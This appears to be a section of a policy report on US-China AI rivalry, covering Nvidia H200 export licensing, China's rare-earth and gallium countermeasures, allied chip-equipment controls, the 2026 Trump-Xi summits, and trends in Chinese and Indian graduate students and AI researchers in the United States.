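The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position. It thought that selling millions of H200s could upend the AI competition, but that limited sales, with each shipment used as leverage, would have much smaller effects and might help Nvidia regain some of the market. Actual sales were small, mainly because Beijing held them back. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia received in the quarter to October would buy about 89,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*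 (James, 2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Beijing limited imports of H200s even though commentary in Chinese state media openly acknowledged a shortage of advanced computing power. This embarrassed both sides of the debate over the sales. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because no Chinese chip could match them, while supporters of the sales had hoped to win Chinese customers back from Huawei. Both paid too little attention to a dispute within China, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes as a choice between faster AI development and independence in chips.

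### Slower progress or faster substitution

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. The October 2022 rule is especially hard to study because it covered the whole country, so no group of Chinese AI companies kept normal access to the best chips. The controls may have both slowed China and sped up its replacement of foreign technology. China could have less computing power in 2026 than it would have had without them, but more in the 2030s.

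The answer depends on how much the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip output. Suppose that China makes 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year, and that without controls it would also import 2 million a year and increase its own output by 50 percent annually. If controls raise that growth to 100 percent, China's annual supply overtakes the level it would have reached without them in the third year. If they raise it only to 60 percent, this takes until the fifth year. It would take longer if imports would also have grown without controls, and longer still for China's total stock of chips to catch up. No published study has measured how much the controls have raised the growth of China's AI chip output.

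Researchers could estimate how much the controls sped up substitution by comparing growth in Chinese production of restricted equipment with growth in unrestricted equipment that is about as hard to make. Faster growth in the restricted types would suggest that the controls had an effect. The overall rise in Chinese equipment makers' market share can't show this, because Beijing was subsidising them and then began requiring factories to buy from them.

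The H200s in Hong Kong could test the protected-market argument more directly. If Beijing released them and Huawei still sold everything it made at the same price, the American ban was probably adding little to Huawei's revenue. If customers cancelled orders or Huawei had to cut prices, the ban was helping it.

The new American restrictions on rented computing power will test whether a shortage slows Chinese AI development. If companies that relied on renting fall behind Chinese competitors with their own chips, that would be good evidence that it does. If they keep pace, efficiency may be making up for the lost computing power, but researchers would first have to rule out smuggling and distillation.

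Sales outside China would be the best evidence of whether substitution has produced competitive chips. Customers in China may choose Huawei because they can't get anything better or because officials tell them to. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil who can get chips from Huawei or a foreign rival has to judge them on price and performance. Huawei doesn't yet have enough chips to make that test possible.

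## China's countermeasures and the role of allies

Denying China technology can hurt the United States beyond chipmakers' lost sales, because China can retaliate. China dominates the supply of several minerals that foreign factories need, and in 2025 it used that dominance to win concessions from Washington. The United States also needs other governments' help to withhold technology, since companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of the products it wants to keep from China.

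### How a hub becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how world trade came to depend on a few hubs and how governments exploit them. In a network of banks or factories, newcomers tend to connect to those that already have the most connections, because a widely used service is more valuable and its operator learns faster. Over time, most business passes through a few hubs. This pattern is hard to undo because a company that wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave with it.

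Businesses build hubs for efficiency, but a government with power over one can use it to watch what passes through or to cut others off. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. For either, the government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The United States and its allies could together shut a country out of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States could collect information from the internet on its own, but it had no institutions that could order another country cut off from it.

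In AI chips, the main hubs are TSMC and ASML. Neither is American, so Washington reaches them through its rules on foreign goods made with American technology, or through their own governments. China's hubs are its refineries for rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Farrell and Newman excluded commodities with many suppliers from their theory, but that exclusion doesn't cover rare earths. Although many countries have deposits, separating the metals is difficult and polluting, and most refiners outside China closed decades ago. Until April 2025, the only large rare-earth mine in the United States sent much of its output to China for processing. China gained the legal means to restrict exports in 2020, when it passed a comprehensive export control law.

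### Rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony

The shares below are approximate and come from government and industry estimates for 2023 and 2024.

| Material | China's share of world supply | Typical uses | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 70% of mining, 90% of refining | Magnets for motors, missiles and disk drives | Licences for seven of the metals since April 2025 |
| Gallium | 98% of primary production | Radar, power electronics, LEDs | Licences since August 2023 |
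| Germanium | 60% of refining | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | Licences since August 2023 |
| Antimony | Half of mining | Flame retardants, ammunition | Licences since September 2024 |

A Chinese company that wants to export any of these must apply to the commerce ministry and name the foreign customer, the final user and the purpose. The ministry can take 45 working days to decide. It can slow a whole industry without announcing a ban, and Beijing learns from the applications which foreign companies rely on which materials. The licensing system therefore gives China both a chokepoint and some of the panopticon effect.

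On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. Some of the banned minerals still reached the United States, much as restricted American chips still reach China. Reuters found that the United States imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico in the next five months than in almost the whole of the previous three years. The direct damage was likely to be small. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of its annual output.

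Rare earths gave China much more leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. European parts makers, who had no part in the tariffs, reported that Beijing had granted only about a quarter of their applications by early June. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes purchasing managers across three continents scrambling for supplies, and electronics and defence factories considering cutting shifts.

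The materials that caused this disruption are cheap. The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, while the April 2025 restriction on a single chip, the H20, led Nvidia to record a $4.5 billion charge. China therefore gives up little revenue by withholding rare earths, while American chip controls cost American companies far more. But the low value of the trade also makes it cheap for other countries to subsidise their own production. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the American mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries still take years to build. Japan began looking for other suppliers in 2010, after China cut off its rare earths during a territorial dispute, but over a decade later it still bought more than half of its supply from China.

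### What Washington conceded

In late May 2025, Washington stopped the main suppliers of chip-design software from selling to China. It lifted the ban in early July, after Beijing promised to approve rare-earth exports faster. That month the administration also reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip had been part of the deal on rare-earth magnets. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the reversal, so rare earths may not have been the main reason for it.

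On 29 September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. On 9 October China announced rare-earth rules modelled on American export controls. Certain products made anywhere in the world, such as magnets, would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing would review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. These rules would have extended China's control from its direct customers to whole supply chains. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Both governments suspended their new rules for a year from 10 November, though China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

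An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that Beijing persuaded the administration to roll back tariffs and narrow some of its planned export restrictions. It attributes this to China's refusal to buy American farm goods and the threat to car factories and military production. However, the core chip controls, including the limits on Nvidia's best chips and on chipmaking machines, stayed in place throughout the confrontation.

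### China's controls on its own AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposed bans cover large models trained on sensitive state data and AI agents that serve the government, the armed forces or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry also wants to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

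Under the controls, installing a restricted Chinese model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export and needs a licence. Foreign customers can use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface without an export licence. Chinese companies that run models in their own data centres abroad would get automatic licences, as would developers who release AI technology openly. Technology that is already public is exempt.

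Companies have had to register exports of all 40 technologies since the day of the announcement, before the list was final, under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The requirement also covers deals already under way and foreign takeovers of the Chinese owner of a listed technology. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

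The draft gives China much less leverage over other countries than its minerals do. Customers who lose access to a Chinese model can switch to an American or French one, and Beijing can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The draft is more likely meant to keep valuable methods at home and give officials a say over later releases. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing imposed such limits, American companies that have built products on cheap Chinese models would have to pay more or fall behind on upgrades, and China would lose some of the foreign users it has worked to attract.

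### A threat, then a two-month extension

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded within a day to the American rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing power. The foreign ministry called it "economic coercion". The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

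In November 2026 China declined to use an obvious countermeasure, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended the ban in November 2025, and the suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. On 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, and quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of goodwill.

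The second suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the first. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said its expiry date roughly matches the end of the US-China trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January, so Beijing will have 17 days after that to decide whether to let the ban return. As of early December, Beijing had not announced any countermeasure specifically to the November rule.

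### What four allies control and stand to lose

If American companies alone stopped selling chipmaking machines to China, foreign competitors could take many of their orders. A US House committee found in October 2025 that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five largest makers of these machines in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. Three of the five are American, and the others are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

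The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced immersion machines, which use an older ultraviolet technology and project the light through a layer of water to print finer patterns. SMIC uses such machines to make chips for Huawei. Chinese factories stocked up on the machines they could still buy, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. Further restrictions would therefore cost ASML far more than the original ones did.

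Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's machines for coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese firms make most of those chemicals. Tokyo Electron earned over 40 percent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. Carmakers have more to fear from Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Toyota had privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off mineral supplies if Japan tightened its chip controls.

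South Korea's main contribution is high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, which American law bars them from selling to China as separate stacks. Samsung makes about 40 percent of its flash memory in China, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory there. Their Chinese factories need American equipment, which they had standing permission to import until the end of 2025. Washington now gives approval a year at a time, which lets it pressure its ally's companies as well as China's.

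Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. TSMC gets only about a tenth of its revenue from China and can sell its best chips elsewhere, so the commercial loss is modest. The security risk is harder to judge. Some Taiwanese believe that China's dependence on the island's chips discourages an attack. If they are right, restricting sales removes some of that protection.

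China can also retaliate against US allies directly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, because it feared that the company's technology would move to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Honda cut production in North America because it lacked chips that cost a few cents each. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control.

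The MATCH Act, as introduced by members of both US parties in April 2026, would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on important chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography machines, and on servicing the equipment in China's leading chip factories. If a government missed the deadline, Washington would apply its own restrictions to that country's products. Unlike a ban on new sales, the servicing restriction would affect machines that China already owns. It could hurt Chinese chipmakers quickly, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

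Supporters of the bill can cite the $38 billion as evidence that persuasion has been too slow. But the allies reasonably object that Washington wants ASML to give up sales of older machines while allowing Nvidia to offer China the H200 and taking 25 percent of the value. During the Cold War, allies cooperated best when the United States followed the same rules it asked of them. Compulsion would also give foreign toolmakers more reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would eventually weaken Washington's hold over them. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. Supporters of tougher controls were using the scandal over Jensen Huang to push for three bills restricting technology exports, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026).

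### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings led to a Board of Trade, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. The two governments had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

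In Shenzhen, the two presidents extended that principle to other military uses of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either side could check the other's compliance. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by AI would arguably satisfy the agreement, so it may change little in practice. But it gives the two armed forces a starting point for negotiating something more precise.

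The meeting made no progress on the dispute over chips. Bessent said the H200 remained the best American AI chip that China could buy with a licence, and blamed the lack of sales on a "paucity of orders" from China. He didn't mention that Beijing was holding up the chips already in Hong Kong. The new restrictions on rented computing power also stayed in place. China Money Network reported that the first official accounts gave no starting date for the tariff cuts. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year's three but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further export controls, because other parts of his administration were driving them.

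Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Beijing has reason to hurry because a new Congress takes office in early January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects its Democrats to press for strict controls on advanced chips. The truce expires a few days later. If the presidents don't extend it, the minerals ban could return on 28 January, three weeks before data centres need American licences to keep serving Chinese companies.

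## Graduate students and researchers from China and India

The United States depends on other countries for AI researchers as well as for chips. People on temporary visas earned 61 percent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). China and India send the most students, and most of those who earn doctorates in science or engineering are still in the United States five years later. But fewer foreign students are now starting American degrees, and China keeps a growing share of its best AI researchers at home.

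### From a university place to a green card

Foreign students admitted to an American university need a student visa, usually the F-1. They have to convince a consular officer that they can pay for the course and intend to go home afterwards, which is a problem for those who hope to stay. A 2020 presidential proclamation also lets officials turn away Chinese graduate students who have studied or worked at institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces, as the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 explains in *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026).

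After graduating, students can work on their student visa for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can extend this by two years. An employer who wants to keep them longer usually applies for an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Companies share 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Demand usually exceeds this cap, but a graduate with three years of OPT can try several times. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, so a new computer science PhD can take a university job without competing for one of the 85,000.

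In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* argues that the fee deters companies from hiring foreign graduates, but guidance issued a month later exempted most people who were already in the country and switching from a student visa.

An H-1B normally lasts up to six years. Staying permanently requires a green card, and Indians face the longest wait. Congress provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. People born in any one country can ordinarily receive no more than 7 percent of them, or about 9,800. The limit is the same for every country, including India with its 1.4 billion people. In October 2025, Indians in the category for workers with advanced degrees could receive green cards only if they had joined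 the queue before April 2013. The cutoff was April 2021 for people born in China and December 2023 for those born in most other countries.

Indians can keep renewing their H-1Bs while they wait, so the wait doesn't force them to leave. But they depend on an employer to sponsor them, can't easily quit to start a company, and have about 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. People who join the queue now may wait much longer than 12 years, because it has grown since 2013.

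### Sixty thousand fewer Indian graduate students

The Institute of International Education's annual *Open Doors* survey counted 423,078 foreign graduate students in the 2025/26 academic year, 13 percent fewer than the year before (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*). The number of master's students fell 22 percent, while the number of doctoral students rose 3 percent. The survey also counts people on OPT as students, although most have already graduated.

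| 2025/26 | From India | Change | From China | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 116,609 | −34% | 114,043 | −5% |
| Undergraduates | 39,711 | −1% | 74,594 | −5% |
| On OPT | 182,201 | +27% | 61,545 | −1% |
| Total, including non-degree students | 339,435 | −6% | 254,458 | −4% |

The number of Indian graduate students fell 34 percent from the year before, a drop of about 60,000. The total for all countries fell by about 63,000, so India accounts for nearly all of the decline. The number of Chinese graduate students fell by about 6,000.

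India's losses show up at master's level because most Indian graduate students are taking master's degrees. Chinese students are the largest group of foreign doctoral graduates. From 2020 to 2023 they earned 23,345 American doctorates in science and engineering, compared with 9,345 for Indians, according to *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026) by NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science. By 2023, however, Indians outnumbered Chinese in American graduate schools.

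Chinese graduate enrolment has slipped gradually from about 137,000 in 2019/20, while Indian enrolment shot up after the pandemic and then collapsed. The total number of Indians fell by only 6 percent in 2025/26 because the large classes that arrived in 2022 and 2023 had graduated and moved on to OPT, which accounted for more than half of the Indians in the survey. Much smaller classes are now following them, so the number on OPT should fall as well.

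Participation in Optional Practical Training (OPT) may have started to fall. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports a 6 percent drop, the first in five years, in a preliminary autumn 2026 survey of about 800 institutions. Alonso also pointed to a months-long pause in processing OPT applications from countries under President Trump's travel ban, which did not cover China or India. The administration has proposed charging universities $70,000 for each OPT student, but the rule was not final in mid-November, according to ABC News' *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities* (2026).

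The same survey found 15 percent fewer foreign graduate students than a year earlier, 3 percent fewer undergraduates and 15 percent fewer new students. *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 88 percent of the institutions with declines blamed the visa application process, 70 percent travel restrictions, 60 percent competition from other countries and 45 percent costs. These are administrators' opinions about students who mostly never arrived, but visa statistics are consistent with them. The United States issued 56.6 percent fewer student visas to Indians in 2025 than in 2024, and 28 percent fewer to Chinese, according to Alexander's *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (2026). Those figures don't distinguish people who were refused visas from people who never applied.

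### Why the doctoral total is still rising

Although the number of doctoral students rose by 3 percent, the number starting fell sharply. In science, engineering and health, 19,915 people on temporary visas began full-time doctorates in 2025, down 16.2 percent from 23,756 in 2024, according to 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that the total number of full-time doctoral students on temporary visas still rose by 2 percent, to 124,524.

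The total number of doctoral students can rise even when fewer new students enter, because a doctorate takes so long. If everyone took exactly six years, the total in any year would be the sum of the last six entering classes. In 2025, the 19,348 people who entered in 2019 would have left and 19,915 new students would have arrived. The total would have risen slightly even though the new class was a sixth smaller than the one before it.

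The class that entered in 2020, which had only 13,429 people because of the pandemic, finishes in 2026. If new classes stay at their 2025 size, total enrolment in this simple model rises until 2027 and doesn't fall below its 2025 level until 2030. Anyone who watches only the total would notice the problem about five years late. A master's course, by contrast, lasts one or two years, so a small entering class reduces the total almost at once.

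New doctoral classes probably shrank again in 2026. Doctoral admissions for that autumn fell by 15 percent at 55 leading research universities, according to the Association of American Universities. Applications from abroad fell by 21 percent, while applications from Americans rose by 3 percent. At 42 of the association's members, the number of new doctoral students of all nationalities fell by 11 percent, 知识分子 reported.

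The number of American citizens and permanent residents starting doctorates also fell in 2025, by 4.4 percent, so visa policy can't be the whole explanation. Universities usually pay doctoral students from research grants, and 周 argues that they can't promise five or six years of support when federal funding is uncertain. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, new federal awards fell by more than 20 percent in a year, and the incoming class of graduate students was almost 20 percent smaller than in 2024.

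The Council of Graduate Schools (CGS) survey *Status of 2025 International Student Admissions* found that foreign doctoral applicants were accepting offers at least as readily as before, while master's applicants were accepting fewer. CGS suggested that the two groups may judge the cost and value of an American degree differently. The result is tentative because only 17 percent of institutions responded, but it implies that the doctoral decline of 2025 came largely from universities making fewer offers. Applicants were also pulling back by the following year, when CGS's *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) found fewer foreign applications as well as fewer offers for both types of degree.

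### What each degree contributes

Master's students mostly pay their own fees, study for a year or two and look for jobs in industry. When fewer come, universities lose income immediately and employers soon have fewer new software engineers and data specialists to hire. These graduates often fit AI into the systems of banks and hospitals, so the loss affects the use of AI more than its invention.

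Employers can adjust by hiring Americans, more of whom are taking the relevant degrees. In 2025 the number of citizens and permanent residents in full-time master's programmes in science, engineering and health rose by about 12,900, which offset a third of the 38,650 drop among temporary visa holders. Companies can also hire Indian engineers in India, but then the skills, wages and future start-ups are more likely to stay there.

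Doctoral students are harder to replace. They do much of the research in university laboratories, and some later lead research teams or train new researchers. The number of American citizens and permanent residents in full-time doctoral programmes hardly changed in 2025. Each person who didn't start a doctorate that year means one fewer new researcher in about 2031. If AI systems do most AI research by then, the shortage may matter less for the American lead in AI models, but chip design, materials science and medicine would also have fewer researchers.

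A fall in master's students may also reduce the number of doctoral students later, because some people use a master's degree to try out research or qualify for a doctoral program.

### Five and ten years after the doctorate

The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates still living in the United States a given number of years after their degree. The official figures, as of February 2023, come from NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), which the National Science Board uses in its 2026 *Indicators*.

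| Doctoral graduates | After about five years (2017–19 graduates) | After about ten years (2012–14 graduates) |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 83% | 85% |
| From India | 86% | 75% |
| From all countries | 73% | 68% |
| In computer and mathematical sciences, all countries | 75% | 76% |

The columns describe different people, so the figures don't show that 2 percent of Chinese graduates came back, or that 11 percent of Indian graduates left, between their fifth and tenth years. The earlier group of Indians may have been less likely to stay from the start.

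Long waits for green cards may be one reason some Chinese and Indian graduates leave the United States. In *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs* (2020), Kahn and MacGarvie found that delays of at least five and a half years lowered the stay rate of Indian graduates by 8.9 percentage points, and that each year of delay lowered the rate for Chinese graduates by 2.4 points. If these effects still hold, speeding up green cards would keep more people with doctorates in the country, though most would stay anyway.

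China contributes far more people than India, although its five-year stay rate is slightly lower. Of the 15,850 Chinese who graduated between 2017 and 2019, about 13,200 were still in the United States in 2023, compared with about 4,900 Indians who graduated in the same period.

These graduates started their doctorates around 2011 to 2014, before US-China relations soured. Students' stated plans at graduation are a more recent sign. The share of Chinese doctoral graduates who intended to stay fell from 82.7 percent in 2012–15 to 78.7 percent in 2020–23, while the Indian share rose from 86.0 to 88.4 percent. Such plans have been a fair guide in the past. About 82 percent of the Chinese who graduated in 2016–19 planned to stay, and 83 percent of those who graduated in 2017–19 did. The next Chinese stay rate may therefore be a few points lower, but these figures don't suggest an exodus.

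### What the United States loses when a scientist leaves

Surveys are a poor way to find people who have moved abroad, because emigrants are harder to reach and less likely to answer. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses publications instead. It links people who earned STEM doctorates from American universities between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers, using a machine-learning model trained on career histories from a public register of scientists. The employer named on each paper shows where the graduate was working.

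About 10 percent of the graduates were publishing from another country five years after their doctorates, 20 percent after ten years and 25 percent after 15. These are shares of all graduates, including Americans, so they can't be compared directly with the stay rates of foreigners, who have made up 40 to 45 percent of graduates since the early 1990s. If every emigrant had been foreign, about half of the foreign graduates would have left within 15 years. Some emigrants were Americans, so the true share is lower. The study also included only people with at least five papers, which leaves out engineers who joined a company and stopped publishing.

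Between 20 and 30 percent of people whose dissertations dealt with AI left the United States within 15 years. China has been the most common destination since the mid-2000s, though only a minority of those who leave go there. Of the 2015–19 graduates who left within five years, about half went to Asia. Among those who moved to East or South Asia, 40 percent went to China and only 3 percent to India. Those who went to China were roughly one in five emigrants, or about 2 percent of all graduates.

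Shvadron and colleagues then asked who uses an emigrant's research. Patents cite the scientific papers they build on, so the owners of the citing patents give some idea of where the science turned into technology. American owners accounted for about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to papers the emigrants wrote before leaving, and about 50 percent of those to papers they wrote afterwards. The new home country's share rose from 2 percent to 10 percent.

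An emigrant's later work still benefits American companies more than those of the country that gained the scientist. But the American share, 50 percent, is the same as for foreign science in general, so having trained the scientist gives the United States no visible advantage after he or she leaves. That share reflects how good American companies are at using research from anywhere. The 20-point drop is a rough measure of the benefit of having the scientist nearby.

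The average may be a poor guide to AI researchers who move to China. It covers every field and destination over several decades, and for most of that time Chinese companies had little capacity to use advanced research. Patents are also a poor measure of AI work, because developers often keep their best methods secret or release them as code. And a scientist who goes home to found a rival company can help China more than citation counts would show.

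### Eighty-seven out of 100

For AI, the best evidence on who stays comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study. It began with a sample of 675 researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference had accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

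Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, more than half of them at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Another 40 were professors. They had stayed through visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt the US government had racially profiled them.

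A sample of 100 leaves room for error, but the result fits the high stay rates of Chinese doctoral graduates generally. It is weaker evidence about younger researchers, because people who already had a paper at a leading conference in 2019 could choose among good American jobs, and by 2025 many had probably secured the right to stay.

Those who went back were few but influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot in 2023, and its Kimi K3 model set off talk in July 2026 that America's lead was disappearing.

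The United States can therefore have a retention rate of 87 percent and still suffer a serious loss, because the rate counts Yang the same as any other graduate. No one can know what he would have done in California. He might have started a similar company there, or joined Google as one of many senior researchers. American start-ups still benefit, since they can download and build on the Kimi models.

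### Returning scientists and their colleagues

More scientists have been returning to China, although the most detailed figures come from outside AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who examined more than 600,000 papers in top journals, mainly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They identified ethnically Chinese scientists by their names and counted those whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The annual count rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. In total, nearly 10,000 scientists returned, more than half of them from the United States.

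Among Chinese scientists based in the United States, the top half by citations have become more likely to return to China relative to the bottom half. The gap between the two groups' chances of returning was about 3 percentage points larger in 2022 than in 2003, and chemistry accounts for almost all of the change. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, but life scientists who returned fell behind theirs.

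The study also found benefits for scientists who had never left. After a first joint paper with a returnee, a local scientist's citation score was about 8 percent higher that year and 15 percent higher three years later. The comparison used scientists who already had foreign co-authors, so a first international collaboration can't explain the gain. At a typical institution, one extra returnee was associated with a 17 percent higher score among scientists who had worked with neither returnees nor foreigners. This result is less certain because returnees may choose institutions that are already improving, though the study controlled for each institution's strength.

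If AI resembles chemistry, a few returnees could raise the standard of whole laboratories, and the ten in the Carnegie sample would matter more than one would expect from so small a group. But AI may differ from chemistry, because AI researchers share methods quickly in online papers and code, so their colleagues in China have less need of someone who has worked abroad. However, it is hard to learn from a paper how to run very large training projects.

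### Attracting the people who have not come yet

The United States has lately done much better at keeping researchers who are already there than at attracting new ones. Counts of authors at NeurIPS show how the supply of researchers has changed. The figures for 2019 and 2022 are from Sheehan and Zhuang, and those for 2025 are from a count by The Economist, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

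| NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started out in China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Working or studying in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working or studying in the United States | 59% | 42% | Not given |
| Share of those from China who were in China | 37% | Not given | Nearly 70% |

In 2019, most leading researchers from China worked or studied abroad, mainly in the United States. By 2025, more than two-thirds were in China. About three-fifths had stayed there for further study, so many of them were not returnees. The counts may not use identical methods, but the changes are too large for differences in method to explain.

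The share of the group who were educated in China and working there rose from 11 percent in 2019 to about 35 percent in 2025. This increase came mostly from growth in China rather than departures from America. Chinese-educated researchers based outside China made up about 18 percent of the 2019 group (63 percent of the 29 percent educated in China) and 15 percent of the 2025 group (30 percent of the half educated in China). Their number probably rose, since NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019.

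Conference counts probably also overstate China's strength somewhat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep much of their best work private, so many of their researchers no longer appear at NeurIPS, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish a good deal.

India is also a source of researchers for the United States, although it gets less attention. In 2019, 11 percent of the NeurIPS researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in India, compared with 27 percent in China and 31 percent in the United States. India has few leading AI laboratories to draw them home. The United States is more likely to lose India's best students to Canada, Britain or Germany than to a strategic rival.

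Some arithmetic helps in comparing a loss of newcomers with a loss of people already in the country. The number of foreign doctoral graduates who end up working in America is roughly

entrants × share who finish × stay rate.

The number of entrants fell 16.2 percent in 2025. At the present five-year stay rate of 73 percent, this will eventually reduce the number of people who stay by as much as a fall in the stay rate to 61 percent would. The one-year fall in entrants was proportionally larger than the drop in the Chinese stay rate over two decades, which was about a tenth, from a little over 90 percent for graduates of the early 2000s to 83 percent.

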